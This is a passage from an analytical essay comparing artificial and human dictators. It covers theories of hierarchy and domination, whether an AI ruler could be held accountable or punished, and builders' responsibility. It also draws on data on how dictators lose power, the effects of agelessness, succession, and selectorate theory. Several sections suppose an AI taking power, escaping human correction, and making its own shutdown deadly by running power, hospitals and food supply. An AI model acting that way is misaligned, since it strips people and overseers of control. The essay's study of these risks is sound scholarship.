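Niko Kolodny, whose theory makes inferiority the main wrong of hierarchy, gives a different reason for treating machines separately. In a review of Kolodny's 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) explains Kolodny's view that people have claims against standing below others in power, authority or "regard", which includes courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests. Kolodny does not object to every such inequality. It matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape, or if the people are equals in some other respect. For example, a bus driver can order a passenger off the bus without becoming the passenger's superior in the rest of life.

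In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), Kolodny limits the complaint to inferiority "to another natural individual", so an artificial ruler's subjects might not have it. Kolodny says of elections that if I have as much opportunity to influence a decision as anyone else, I cannot point to a person to whom the decision subordinates me. A country where everyone obeys an AI that nobody can influence would pass this test, because everyone's opportunity is equal. No human dictatorship could pass it, because the dictator always has more influence than everyone else.

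This odd sort of equality would be fragile, because the AI could bring back hierarchy by favouring some people over others. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a state that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. White people gain no extra power from this, but the law still treats them as worth more. An artificial ruler could do the same for, say, the engineers who maintain it. According to Pettit, Kolodny also allows that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable even when the power is nobody's superior. So his theory removes only one of the objections to an artificial ruler.

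Sparrow thinks that rule by a superintelligence would be worse in this respect, because people could never be its equals. He expects them to pander to it as dogs and cats do to their owners. A human dictator denies his subjects an equality that they could have had. The dictator was once an ordinary child, and if he loses power he may live as an ordinary person abroad. His subjects know this, which is partly why dictators put so much effort into statues and other displays of superiority.

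Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that people might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence was treating them as equals, even if it was. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens can follow a finance minister's reasons for a tax, or at least find an economist who can, but they might find nobody who could follow a superintelligence's reasons.

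It is hard to say whether being inferior to an AI is worse because equality with it is impossible. People usually complain about being denied something they could have had, and nobody resents being unequal to a mountain. But Wilson reports that, on Kolodny's view, people can have claims against inferiority even where no relationship of equals is "in the offing". Kolodny's view therefore excludes inferiority to an AI only because it is restricted to natural persons.

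That restriction is reasonable for organisations, since it makes no sense to ask whether a nurse in Copenhagen ranks above or below the Danish state. It is less reasonable for an AI that talks to her every morning, gives her orders and expects to be thanked. When Kolodny writes of "artificial persons", he probably does not mean AI, since that is an old term for bodies such as states and companies. Moreover, on his account, a person can become another's inferior by submitting to greater power, for example by fearing its use or feeling grateful when it is not used. The nurse could feel such fear and gratitude towards an AI.

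If his complaint extends to an AI with a personality, an artificial ruler is no better than a human one in this respect. If it doesn't, people under an artificial ruler might have no such complaint, but perhaps only if the ruler were a faceless system that nobody could mistake for a person. It would be strange for the wrongness of a dictatorship to depend on whether the ruler had a name and a pleasant voice. Domination doesn't depend on such things, which is a reason to base the case against artificial rule on it.

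### Whether it would be more like a constitution

Many people live under constitutions that nobody alive wrote and that are very hard to change, yet they don't feel enslaved. Perhaps an artificial ruler that applied the same fixed principles to everyone would be more like a constitution than a dictator. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend a more modest version of this idea. They argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems makes the rule of law more complete, and so reduces domination and hierarchy among people. For example, if a benefits office is automated, no clerk can lose a claimant's form because he dislikes the claimant's accent.

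The idea works best where the rules leave little to decide. Pettit distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only carry out ready-made ones. A town council that wants to keep people safe works out what to do as new dangers appear. The lifeguards it hires have set responses to a few situations, such as a swimmer with cramp in deep water. A program that calculates tax bills from a published schedule has even less freedom. But somebody who governs a country must also deal with situations that nobody planned for.

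Suppose the constitution forbids cruel punishments, and the AI proposes to sentence burglars to a virtual prison where one afternoon feels like ten years. The text does not settle whether this is cruel, so someone has to interpret it. Pettit thinks that courts independent of the rest of the government must continually interpret even basic liberties. If the AI interpreted the constitution itself, it would be deciding the limits of its own power.

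Better engineering would not remove the need for interpretation. List points out that nobody can give a self-driving car complete instructions for every moral choice it might face on the road. Engineers can program moral rules into the car, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but moral rules are very hard to write down. They can instead train it on examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgement but makes its behaviour harder to verify. An artificial ruler's designers would face the same choice. The more closely the ruler resembled a fixed law, the worse it would handle the virtual prison, and to handle that case well it would have to exercise judgement, as rulers do.

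Exceptions raise a similar problem. In a flood, the authorities may have to seize boats and order people out of their homes, whatever the law says about property. An AI that never made exceptions would let people drown to keep a rule. If it could make them, it would have emergency powers, and Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that such powers tend to become normal and spread. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception.

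It also matters who can amend the AI's principles. If the people can change them and enforce the change, the AI holds an office under their constitution. If only the AI can change them, it is a ruler, however detailed the principles are. If nobody can, the people live under the decisions of whoever wrote them. According to Herodotus, the Athenians swore to keep Solon's laws for ten years, and Solon left Athens for that time so that nobody could make him repeal them. The Athenians could change the laws afterwards.

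The comparison with a constitution therefore holds only if humans interpret the AI's principles, decide the exceptions and make the amendments, in which case the AI would be a civil servant rather than a dictator.

### What a penalty would have to be

Romanian soldiers shot Nicolae Ceaușescu on Christmas Day 1989 after a trial of about an hour. In 2012 an international court sentenced Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, to fifty years in prison. Idi Amin died in exile in Saudi Arabia without ever facing a court. Knowing of such cases may restrain a dictator still in office, but it may also persuade him never to retire. Although he risks penalties if he falls, he isn't accountable while he rules, because no forum in his country can penalise him.

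An AI might not be able to deserve a penalty. According to List, an agent is responsible only if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs to judge its choices, and has control over those choices. A dog has goals but fails the first condition. List thinks an AI could in principle meet all three, although building one would be difficult. He uses Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that others can challenge with reasons and that can reply with reasons of their own.

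*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the structure of AI systems built on optimisation prevents them from responding to norms at all. It concludes that they can bear no responsibility, which rests instead with the people who design, deploy and operate them. The dispute is hard to settle by talking to an AI, because one that justifies its conduct well might have acted on the reasons it gives, or might have produced them because people like to hear a justification.

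Even a fully responsible AI would be difficult to punish. Somebody would have to be able to deprive it of something it wanted, against its will, and it would have to expect this for the threat to change what it did. The threat could work even if the AI could not suffer. Courts cannot jail a company, but they can take its money or its operating permit, and companies behave differently as a result. An AI that wanted above all to preserve forests would have a reason to avoid anything that might make it lose control of them. Such penalties would be less satisfying to people who want a wrongdoer to suffer as well as stop. In a 2007 article on autonomous weapons, which List quotes, Sparrow wrote of "the impossibility of punishing the machine".

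The penalty would also have to fall on the right machine. If the ruler ran as ten thousand copies, deleting one would leave it almost intact. Retraining all of them might stop the wrongdoing, but it is unclear whether the resulting system would be the reformed offender or a different agent running on the same hardware.

Anyone with enough power over an AI to punish it could probably just correct it. People punish each other partly because they can't directly change how another person thinks. An AI office-holder would seldom need punishing, because its employers could retrain or replace it. An AI ruler might well need punishing, but nobody in the country would be able to punish it. Foreign states might be able to, by threatening its data centres much as nuclear powers threaten each other now. They would more likely do this to protect themselves than to protect the ruler's subjects.

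Taylor's judges could understand that he had helped rebels who murdered and maimed civilians. Rost also argues that a court that could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning might not know whether the machine had done anything wrong. Drawing on Bovens's account of accountability, Rost argues that the usual checks on power would then weaken together, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

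Shame might still restrain an AI dictator, since engineers could perhaps build one that cared about people's verdict on it, as many human dictators care about their place in history. But this protection would depend on the AI's character, just as the protection of a kindly master's slaves depends on his.

### Whether the builders are to blame, or in charge

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. As List recounts, an inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a human would have been responsible for an act, but it was done by something we don't treat as responsible, and no one else is fully responsible for it. When a company creates such a gap, List would blame the company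 itself.

For AI, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or a human representative takes on their liability. Where neither is realistic, owners could be liable for any harm, regardless of fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability closes the responsibility gap only where there is already independent reason to hold a group responsible. An artificial ruler presents a more basic problem, because all these remedies need a regulator or court with authority over the AI. They could apply to the companies that built it, but only until it took power.

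List compares an AI's designers to parents, who usually aren't to blame for what their adult children do. He still holds people responsible to the extent that they designed, authorised or operated the system. The builders of an artificial ruler would deserve more blame than this comparison suggests, because parents don't design their children's characters and very few give them military power. Knowingly building a ruler that nobody can stop is a serious wrong, even if the ruler turns out to be gentle.

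Blaming an AI's builders becomes less useful as time passes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an autonomous AI may have no human operator, and that responsibility may become so diffuse that it loses its force. Agelessness makes this worse because an artificial ruler can outlive its builders. If it committed a massacre in the 250th year of its reign, nobody could punish or deter the builders. An ageless human dictator who did the same could at least stand trial if caught.

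Under a human dictatorship, it is usually fairly easy to know whom to blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a formal result by Braham and van Hees about certain kinds of group decision. If such a procedure neither leaves a gap in responsibility nor fragments it, a single agent must determine the outcome. They call this a dictatorship in a technical sense. Clear responsibility is almost the only advantage of such an arrangement, and people would lose it if the single agent were a machine that could not be responsible.

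All this assumes that the builders have given up control. If they secretly keep a password that makes the AI obey them, they are the dictators rather than the AI, because they can overrule it. The country is then under human rule with an automated state. On Pettit's view this is true even if they never use the password, provided they know they have it. Kolodny's complaint applies too, since the builders are humans who stand above everyone else. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that developers already dominate the people who use their AI systems. Ordinary users can at least close the program, which the subjects of an automated state could not do.

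Builders who keep only an off switch are harder to classify. They can't order the AI to lower taxes, but they can threaten to shut it down unless it does. If it gives in, they share in ruling the country, and might come to rule it outright. But the threat works only if the AI believes it. Once the AI ran the power stations, the hospitals and the food supply, shutting it down might kill a large part of the population, including the builders. They might then be no freer than anyone else, even though they still had the switch.

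## How human dictators lose power and what changes when they die

Most dictators lose power while they are still alive, which weakens Musk's point that a human dictator will at least die one day. But Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, so death may matter most for the dictators people have in mind when they worry about endless tyranny. A dictatorship can also survive the dictator's death. Two members of the Kim family have died while ruling North Korea, and each time the next Kim took over.

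### How dictators leave office

Most dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from crowds. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik was able to determine how 303 of the authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell. People inside the regime removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Svolik calls all of these cases coups, whether or not soldiers took part. Popular uprisings removed another 32, and 30 leaders stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Ceaușescu was unusual in falling after a crowd turned on him.

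Svolik's count leaves out natural deaths and constitutional exits such as elections and hereditary successions. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) includes them, and sorts countries by the size of the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Where this group is smallest, 46% of rulers left office irregularly, for instance through a coup or a revolution, and 24% left by the country's normal procedures. Foreign powers removed 8%, and 13% died in office. Where the group is slightly larger, 10% died in office.

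A dictator's risk of losing power also varies with the kind of dictatorship. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz cover 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They find that, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, a military dictator has a 16% to 20% chance of losing power in any given year, and a monarch about 5%. Across all the regimes, it takes about seven years on average for someone to oust the ruler.

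Rulers who get through the early years are much more likely to die in office. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers non-monarch dictators who held power after the Cold War. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, death was the most common exit, at 31%, while protests removed 24% and coups 10%. Political scientists call a dictator "personalist" if he holds power himself instead of sharing it with a party or a junta. Death accounted for 40% of exits among personalists who had ruled for twenty years, and 50% among those who were also at least 65.

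Svolik explains the pattern by dividing dictators into two types. The allies of a "contested" autocrat can still threaten to replace him. An "established" autocrat has taken so much power from his allies that they no longer can, so he usually loses power for reasons that have little to do with them. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

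### Rulers who do not age

Stalin had a research programme meant to make him immortal. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing caught Xi Jinping saying that people could soon live to 150 and Vladimir Putin saying that repeated organ transplants could bring immortality (Semafor, *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment*, 2025). The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia today if his programme had worked. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in an interview published as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

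Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long things last, to political scientists' databases of leaders. The model starts with a baseline risk of losing power, which can rise or fall with time in office, and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the ruler, such as age. Sandberg used the estimated effect of each extra year of age to calculate how long rulers would stay in power if they never got older. He estimated that they would stay about four years longer than the current average of twelve years or slightly more.

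He thought this was reassuring. He said few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by "the other scary people they surround themselves with". He was more worried about ageless professors, who would keep getting better at academic intrigue, and suggested limiting people to a century in the same job. He described the model in conversation and did not show the calculation, so the four years are best treated as a rough estimate.

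The four years can be understood through the exit hazard, the chance per year that a ruler still in office loses it. If this chance stayed the same throughout a ruler's time in power, which is unrealistic, the average reign would be one divided by the hazard, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six.

- An average reign of 12 years means a hazard of 1/12, or about 8.3% a year.
- An average reign of 16 years means a hazard of 1/16, or about 6.3% a year.
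- The difference is 1/48, which is a quarter of 1/12.

On these assumptions, ageing causes a quarter of exits from power, and the causes of the rest would threaten an ageless ruler just as much.

A quarter is higher than the 10% to 13% of autocrats who died in office in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's figures. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of rulers, because Sandberg's average of twelve years is well above the seven that Geddes and colleagues report. Ageing also causes exits that nobody records as deaths. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that being ten years older raises a leader's risk of dying in office by about 120% and of irregular removal by about 60%.

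Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that supporters who expect future rewards from a ruler have less reason to stay loyal to one who will soon be dead. The Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines were both seriously ill when they fell, in 1979 and 1986. To test the idea, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked up the causes of death of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. They reasoned that supporters would probably notice a chronic illness such as cancer but could not foresee a sudden infection. In the year of their death, leaders with a chronic illness were nearly four times as likely as healthy leaders to lose power to opponents at home, and leaders who died of other natural causes were about two and a half times as likely.

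Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth was about two percentage points higher in a chronically ill leader's last year, perhaps because such leaders spend more to keep their supporters. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that sick leaders lose power because they govern badly, since bad government should hurt the economy as they decline. They acknowledge that their method is limited because they know when a leader died and of what, but not who knew about the illness at the time.

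Agelessness would therefore protect a ruler from his generals as well as from death, because they would never have reason to expect him to die soon of old age. Sandberg's estimate should include some of this benefit, since his model measures the effect of age on losing power in any way.

Agelessness also helps a ruler more the safer he already is. In the example above, the hazard of 1/12 is 4/48, of which ageing contributes 1/48 and everything else 3/48. If a ruler eliminated two-thirds of the other dangers, perhaps because he no longer needed many generals, his hazard would fall to 2/48 and he would rule for 24 years on average. If he then stopped ageing as well, the hazard would fall to 1/48 and the average would rise to 48 years. Agelessness would add 24 years to his rule, compared with four for a ruler still surrounded by rivals. Sandberg's estimate comes from rulers with human staff,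 so it probably understates how much agelessness would prolong the rule of a dictator with an automated state.

### Where the average misleads

A dictator's risk of losing power changes during his rule. Sandberg said that a new dictator is in great danger because he has many enemies around him. The danger falls as he gets rid of them, stays fairly low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because he is getting old. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) found a similar pattern among Roman emperors, whose risk of a violent death was high when they took the throne, fell until the thirteenth year of rule and then rose rapidly.

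Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use a Weibull model to allow for changing risks. In this model, the risk at any moment is proportional to t^(p−1), where t is the time in office. The risk is constant if p is 1 and falls over time if p is below 1. They estimate that p is close to 1 for leaders who need broad support and about one half for the most autocratic ones. With p at one half, a dictator in his sixteenth year faces about a quarter of the risk he faced in his first. They preferred this to a Cox model like Sandberg's, which assumes that the risks in different political systems stay in the same proportion over time. Their results about health were similar when they tried a Cox model, so Sandberg's choice of model may not have mattered much.

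The risk falls mainly because removals that follow normal procedures become rarer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that an autocrat's risk of a coup or revolution stays roughly constant over time, while his risk of dying naturally increases. This seems to conflict with Svolik's claim that established autocrats have little to fear from their allies. Both might be right if coups become rarer and popular revolts more common, which is roughly the pattern Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found among long-serving dictators.

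An average gain of four years could therefore hide very different effects on different rulers. Most would gain little or nothing, because their colleagues would remove them long before old age became a problem, while a few would gain decades. In a comment on *Forever Leaders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yoav Ravid contrasts Stalin with Bachir Gemayel, whom assassins killed within weeks of his election as president of Lebanon. Agelessness might have kept Stalin in power much longer, but it would not have helped Gemayel.

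A more worrying possibility is that a few ageless rulers could never be removed. Owen, who wrote the post *Against immortality*, raised this when someone pointed him to Sandberg's estimate. He suggested imagining that 2% of dictators could work out how to hold on to their country for a thousand years or more, and he did not expect the existing data to be rich enough to reveal this.

The arithmetic supports his concern. If twenty of a thousand ageless rulers could never be removed, and the other 980 faced a constant hazard of 1/16 per year, the share of the 980 still in power after t years would be e^(−t/16). After twenty years, about 281 of them would be left, and the twenty permanent rulers would make up only 7% of everyone still ruling. After fifty years, 43 would be left, and the permanent rulers' share would be about a third. After a century, only about two would be left, and the permanent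 rulers' share would be about 91%. Even if each of the twenty had a one in a thousand chance of falling every year, their share after a century would still be about 90%.

The average reign is also not useful in this example, because it is infinite if even one of the thousand rules forever. Someone studying only the first ten years of these reigns would have no reason to suspect this. Data on human dictators have the same limitation, since all of them were mortal. Stalin died in 1953, so the record would look the same whether his colleagues would have overthrown him in 1954 or nobody could ever have overthrown him.

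Statisticians can model rulers who are not in danger of removal. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) uses "split-population" models, which estimate separately whether a leader is at risk of irregular removal and, if so, how soon it is likely to happen. These models are useful for forecasting the next coup, but they cannot establish that a leader who looks safe now would still be safe in five hundred years, when the country's economy, neighbours and weapons would all be different.

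The 2% figure is only an illustration, and the true figure could be zero. Another participant in the discussion of *Against immortality* argued that opponents of dictatorship would stop ageing too, and that they greatly outnumber would-be dictators and cooperate more easily. Owen replied that a dictator might target those very people, as he thought had happened in China's Cultural Revolution. Neither could point to evidence about ageless people, but Owen's argument holds if opponents fail to stop dictators in even a few countries.

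Ageless rulers might also behave differently from the mortal ones in Sandberg's data. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who wants to end ageing, has said that people could still kill an immortal tyrant. Charles Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that tyrants already guard themselves carefully and would do so even more if they had an endless life to lose. A would-be assassin would also be risking an endless life. If Rubin is right, the hazard for an ageless ruler would be lower than 1/16, and four extra years would be an underestimate.

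Agelessness might also make coups more likely. A deputy who is fifteen years younger than the dictator can wait for him to die, which is much safer than plotting. Under an ageless dictator, ambitious deputies would have to choose between a coup and giving up. Sandberg mentioned that the men around a dictator may get tired of waiting, but in his data the deputies knew that the ruler would die. It is hard to say whether the extra bodyguards or the extra plotters would matter more.

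### When a dictator dies

A dictatorship can outlast its dictator. Islamic extremists killed Anwar Sadat in 1981 hoping to end Egypt's secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and ruled for almost thirty years. Geddes and colleagues count a regime as continuing if its leadership still comes from the same group under the same basic rules. By that definition, about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy.

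A dictator's natural death changes even less. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) covers all 79 dictators who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their article *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016) gives the main figures.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
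| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Ruler's average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |

Their earlier article, which the website Madan reposted as *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, put the share of regimes that survived a dictator's death at 92%. That figure also comes from 79 deaths, though the period given is 1946 to 2014. The article set no time limit, so 92% probably counts every regime that survived the death itself, while 87% counts those still intact a year later. The difference is about four regimes.

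The gap between 87% and 43% does not mean that a natural death protects a regime, because many of the other exits were revolutions or invasions, which remove the regime and the ruler together. A regime that is falling apart is also likely to lose its dictator before he dies of old age. In *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary from Frantz's university, the researchers infer that a dictator who lasts until his death leaves behind people who like things as they are. These people have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution assigned power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite passed it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, without trouble.

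Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with stronger institutions. Nearly four in five of the personal dictatorships still survived, which agrees with the estimate of 80% in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview about Putin's Russia.

### The danger of naming an heir

A dictator could make his regime safer by choosing a successor in advance, but most avoid it because the heir might build a following and use it to take over early, and other members of the elite might object to the choice. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give several examples. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 and kept much of his influence as head of the security council. Tokayev forced him out of that job during mass protests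 in 2022. Many observers think Mubarak's plan to pass power to his son Gamal turned part of the Egyptian elite against him before the revolution of 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army forced Robert Mugabe from power after concluding that he meant his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

Meng explains in *Constraining Dictatorship* that an heir who is useful to the regime is also dangerous to the ruler, and compares appointing one to handing someone a sword and pointing it at oneself. A vice-president or defence minister who stays in post for years acquires resources and supporters of his own. Other powerful people then know whom to unite behind if the ruler dies, but also if he breaks his promises to them.

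Guinea and Tanzania show the difference this can make. Both became one-party states soon after independence, with a legislature and regular elections. Guinea's president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, kept anyone from becoming an obvious successor. The constitution set out no clear procedure for replacing him. He left the post of defence minister empty for more than half his time in office, and he moved the defence ministers he did appoint after less than three years on average. In 1984 he died after emergency heart surgery in Cleveland, Ohio. Before his colleagues could settle the succession, soldiers under Colonel Lansana Conté seized power. They disbanded the ruling party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution.

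Tanzania's constitution limited presidents to two terms and named the vice-president as successor if a president died. The country's first president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985, and his chosen successor took over peacefully. Nyerere was still alive to help, so a closer comparison with Guinea is 2021, when President John Magufuli died in office. Magufuli's vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took the oath two days later, and the party that had ruled since independence stayed in power.

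An ageless dictator could avoid part of this problem. Because he would not grow old, he would not have to build up a potential rival as his heir. But someone might still kill or overthrow him, and a regime with no plan for that could end as Sékou Touré's did. Agelessness might therefore lengthen individual reigns but make regimes more likely to collapse when those reigns end. An artificial ruler might avoid this by preparing an updated version of itself, if replacing one version with another counts as succession.

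### How much comfort there is in a dictator's death

A dictator's death usually does not bring democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when a ruler of twenty years or more left office by any route, democracy followed within a year in only 24% of cases. For personalists who were at least 65, the figure was 8%. Such rulers have usually spent decades weakening the courts, parties and civic groups that a democracy would need.

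A dictator's death can improve people's lives even when the regime survives, as it does in 87% of cases. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a dictator leaves, especially after a long personalist reign. The Communist Party still ruled the Soviet Union after Stalin died, but it killed far fewer people under Khrushchev. Individual rulers also seem to matter for the economy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe work by Jones and Olken, who treated leaders' natural and accidental deaths as random events and found that growth rates differed significantly from one leader to the next.

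A dictator's death does not always improve matters. De Grey argues that one immortal tyrant might be better than a series of tyrants who get worse, such as Lenin followed by Stalin. Rubin doubts that the immortal tyrant would stay the same, since holding absolute power for so long might corrupt him further. Mortality may also make a dictator more short-sighted. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, finds that economic growth slows when a dictator can expect less time in power. This is hard to reconcile with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding about chronically ill leaders, unless terminal illness affects a ruler differently from ordinary ageing.

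Rubin also thinks that mortality consoles people while the dictator is still alive. He quotes Abraham Lincoln's story of an Eastern king who asked his wise men for a sentence that would always be true and was given "And this, too, shall pass away." A twenty-year-old in Moscow in 1950 could be almost sure that Stalin, who was over seventy, would be gone within thirty years. If Stalin had been ageless, with a hazard of 1/16 a year, the chance would still have been 85%. But the true hazard for such an established autocrat might have been much lower, and his removal would have depended on somebody being able and willing to overthrow him, which death from old age did not.

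## What a ruler needs from soldiers, officials and workers

Old age can remove a dictator without anyone's help, but a coup needs officers who will turn against him, and an uprising rarely succeeds unless soldiers refuse to fire. Dictators face these dangers because no human has ever ruled alone. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and Freestone's *The perennial alignment problem* recounts the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's view that in early human groups, coalitions of weaker men murdered tyrannical leaders at night.

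A ruler needs far more help to run a country than to bully a small group. A president who bans a newspaper needs a policeman to lock the printing works. The policeman might refuse, warn the editor the evening before, or join a plot to arrest the president. So the president has to give him a reason to obey, usually by paying him or threatening to punish him. But someone else has to carry out the punishment, and that person could also refuse. However long the chain of command is, it has to end with people who obey because they expect to do better under this ruler than under the next one.

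A ruler also needs farmers and factory workers to work, whether or not they like him, because their taxes pay the soldiers. Freestone mentions Aristotle's observation that Athens could not do without the ordinary men who rowed its warships. The rowers were poor, and being indispensable helped them win political power.

### The price of loyalty

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues made this dependence the basis of "selectorate theory", which treats politics as the problem of keeping the right supporters. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) divides a country into four groups, each inside the one before. N is everyone who lives in the country. S, the selectorate, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the leader's inner circle. W, the winning coalition, is made up of the essential supporters,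 and L is the leader.

The leader has to balance a budget:

R + N × r × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

R is money that reaches the government without its citizens' work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The next term is the tax that N residents pay, at rate r, on what they produce, f(g). They produce more when the government provides more public goods, g, such as health care and free movement. Those public goods cost p × g, and giving each essential supporter a private reward, z, costs W × z. The leader keeps whatever is left.

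A ruler with ten essential supporters can give each a million dollars for ten million in total. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that an American president needs about 35 million votes, and giving each of those voters a million dollars would cost 35 trillion. Providing things they can all use, such as clean water or working courts, is much cheaper.

A dictator has an advantage over challengers even when they offer supporters as much money, because supporters cannot be sure how a challenger would treat them after winning. A challenger needs W people to take power but can then choose a new inner circle from all S members of the selectorate, the people eligible to join it. A general who changes sides therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in that circle.

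Suppose a ruler needs 10 supporters and can choose them from 1,000 people. One of his generals earns 100 a year and values each future year's pay at nine-tenths of the previous year's. If the general stays loyal, this year's pay is worth 100 to him and all his later pay is worth 900. If he defects, he gets whatever the challenger pays him this year, plus a 1% chance of the same later pay, which is worth 9. The challenger would have to offer him 991 this year, nearly ten years' pay. If only 20 people could do the job, the general's chance of keeping his place under the challenger would be one half, and an offer of 550 would be enough. The example leaves out public goods, which supporters enjoy whichever side they take.

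In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith turn the theory into advice for tyrants. A tyrant should rely on as few supporters as possible, choose them from a large pool, pay them well, tax everyone else heavily, and never help the public at the supporters' expense. Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy, but he kept paying the army's senior officers through droughts, famine and cholera. The people whom Bueno de Mesquita and Smith consulted about Kim Jong-il's North Korea disagreed over whether the number of individuals who really mattered there was seven or eight.

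The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the original results are biased because the method left out a relevant variable. If they are right, coalition size may explain less about the benefits of democracy than the theory's supporters believe. But comparing human and artificial dictators requires only the weaker claim that a ruler falls if enough key supporters abandon him, which Clarke and Stone's criticism does not challenge.

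In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the ruler loses office as soon as one member of the coalition defects to the challenger. A machine that cannot change sides therefore does not count as a member. If such machines did all the coalition's work, the coalition's size, W, would be zero, the ruler would spend nothing on private rewards, and a challenger would have nobody to bribe. By the test of working parts, that would be a difference in kind, whether the ruler was a human or an AI.

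### Loyal or competent

Well-paid supporters can still be dangerous, and the most capable are usually the most dangerous. A general who wins wars is popular with his troops and knows how to use them. In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier explain that this is why dictators have usually chosen loyalty over talent. Hannah Arendt wrote of regimes that filled their posts with "crackpots and fools", whose mediocrity was the best guarantee of their loyalty. A state staffed this way governs badly and copes poorly with emergencies.

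Stalin purged 80 of the Red Army's 100 most senior admirals and generals in the Great Terror of 1936–38, according to Khrushcheva in *El alto precio de la paranoia política*. She sees the same paranoia in Xi Jinping, who has removed about 29 of China's 42 highest-ranking military leaders since 2023.

In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top army leaders with much operational experience. That left the Central Military Commission with two members: Xi, who is not a soldier, and a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. The War on the Rocks essay *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* treats the loss of these commanders and the army's enthusiasm for AI as parts of the same problem: Xi does not trust his commanders and hopes that machines will compensate for them.

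According to the essay, the army's official newspaper published 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 stating that a human commander has the final say over operations that use AI. The number of articles about AI in general grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. It is hard to know how much to trust the promise of human control, since Xi chairs the commission that publishes the newspaper and has removed most of the commanders who would have the final say.

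### Watching subordinates and replacing them

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI could free dictators from having to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, either by watching subordinates closely enough to deter disobedience or by doing their jobs.

China has tried monitoring its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases instead of relying on informants who had interests of their own. It flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, and Gunitsky suspects this was because it worked too well.

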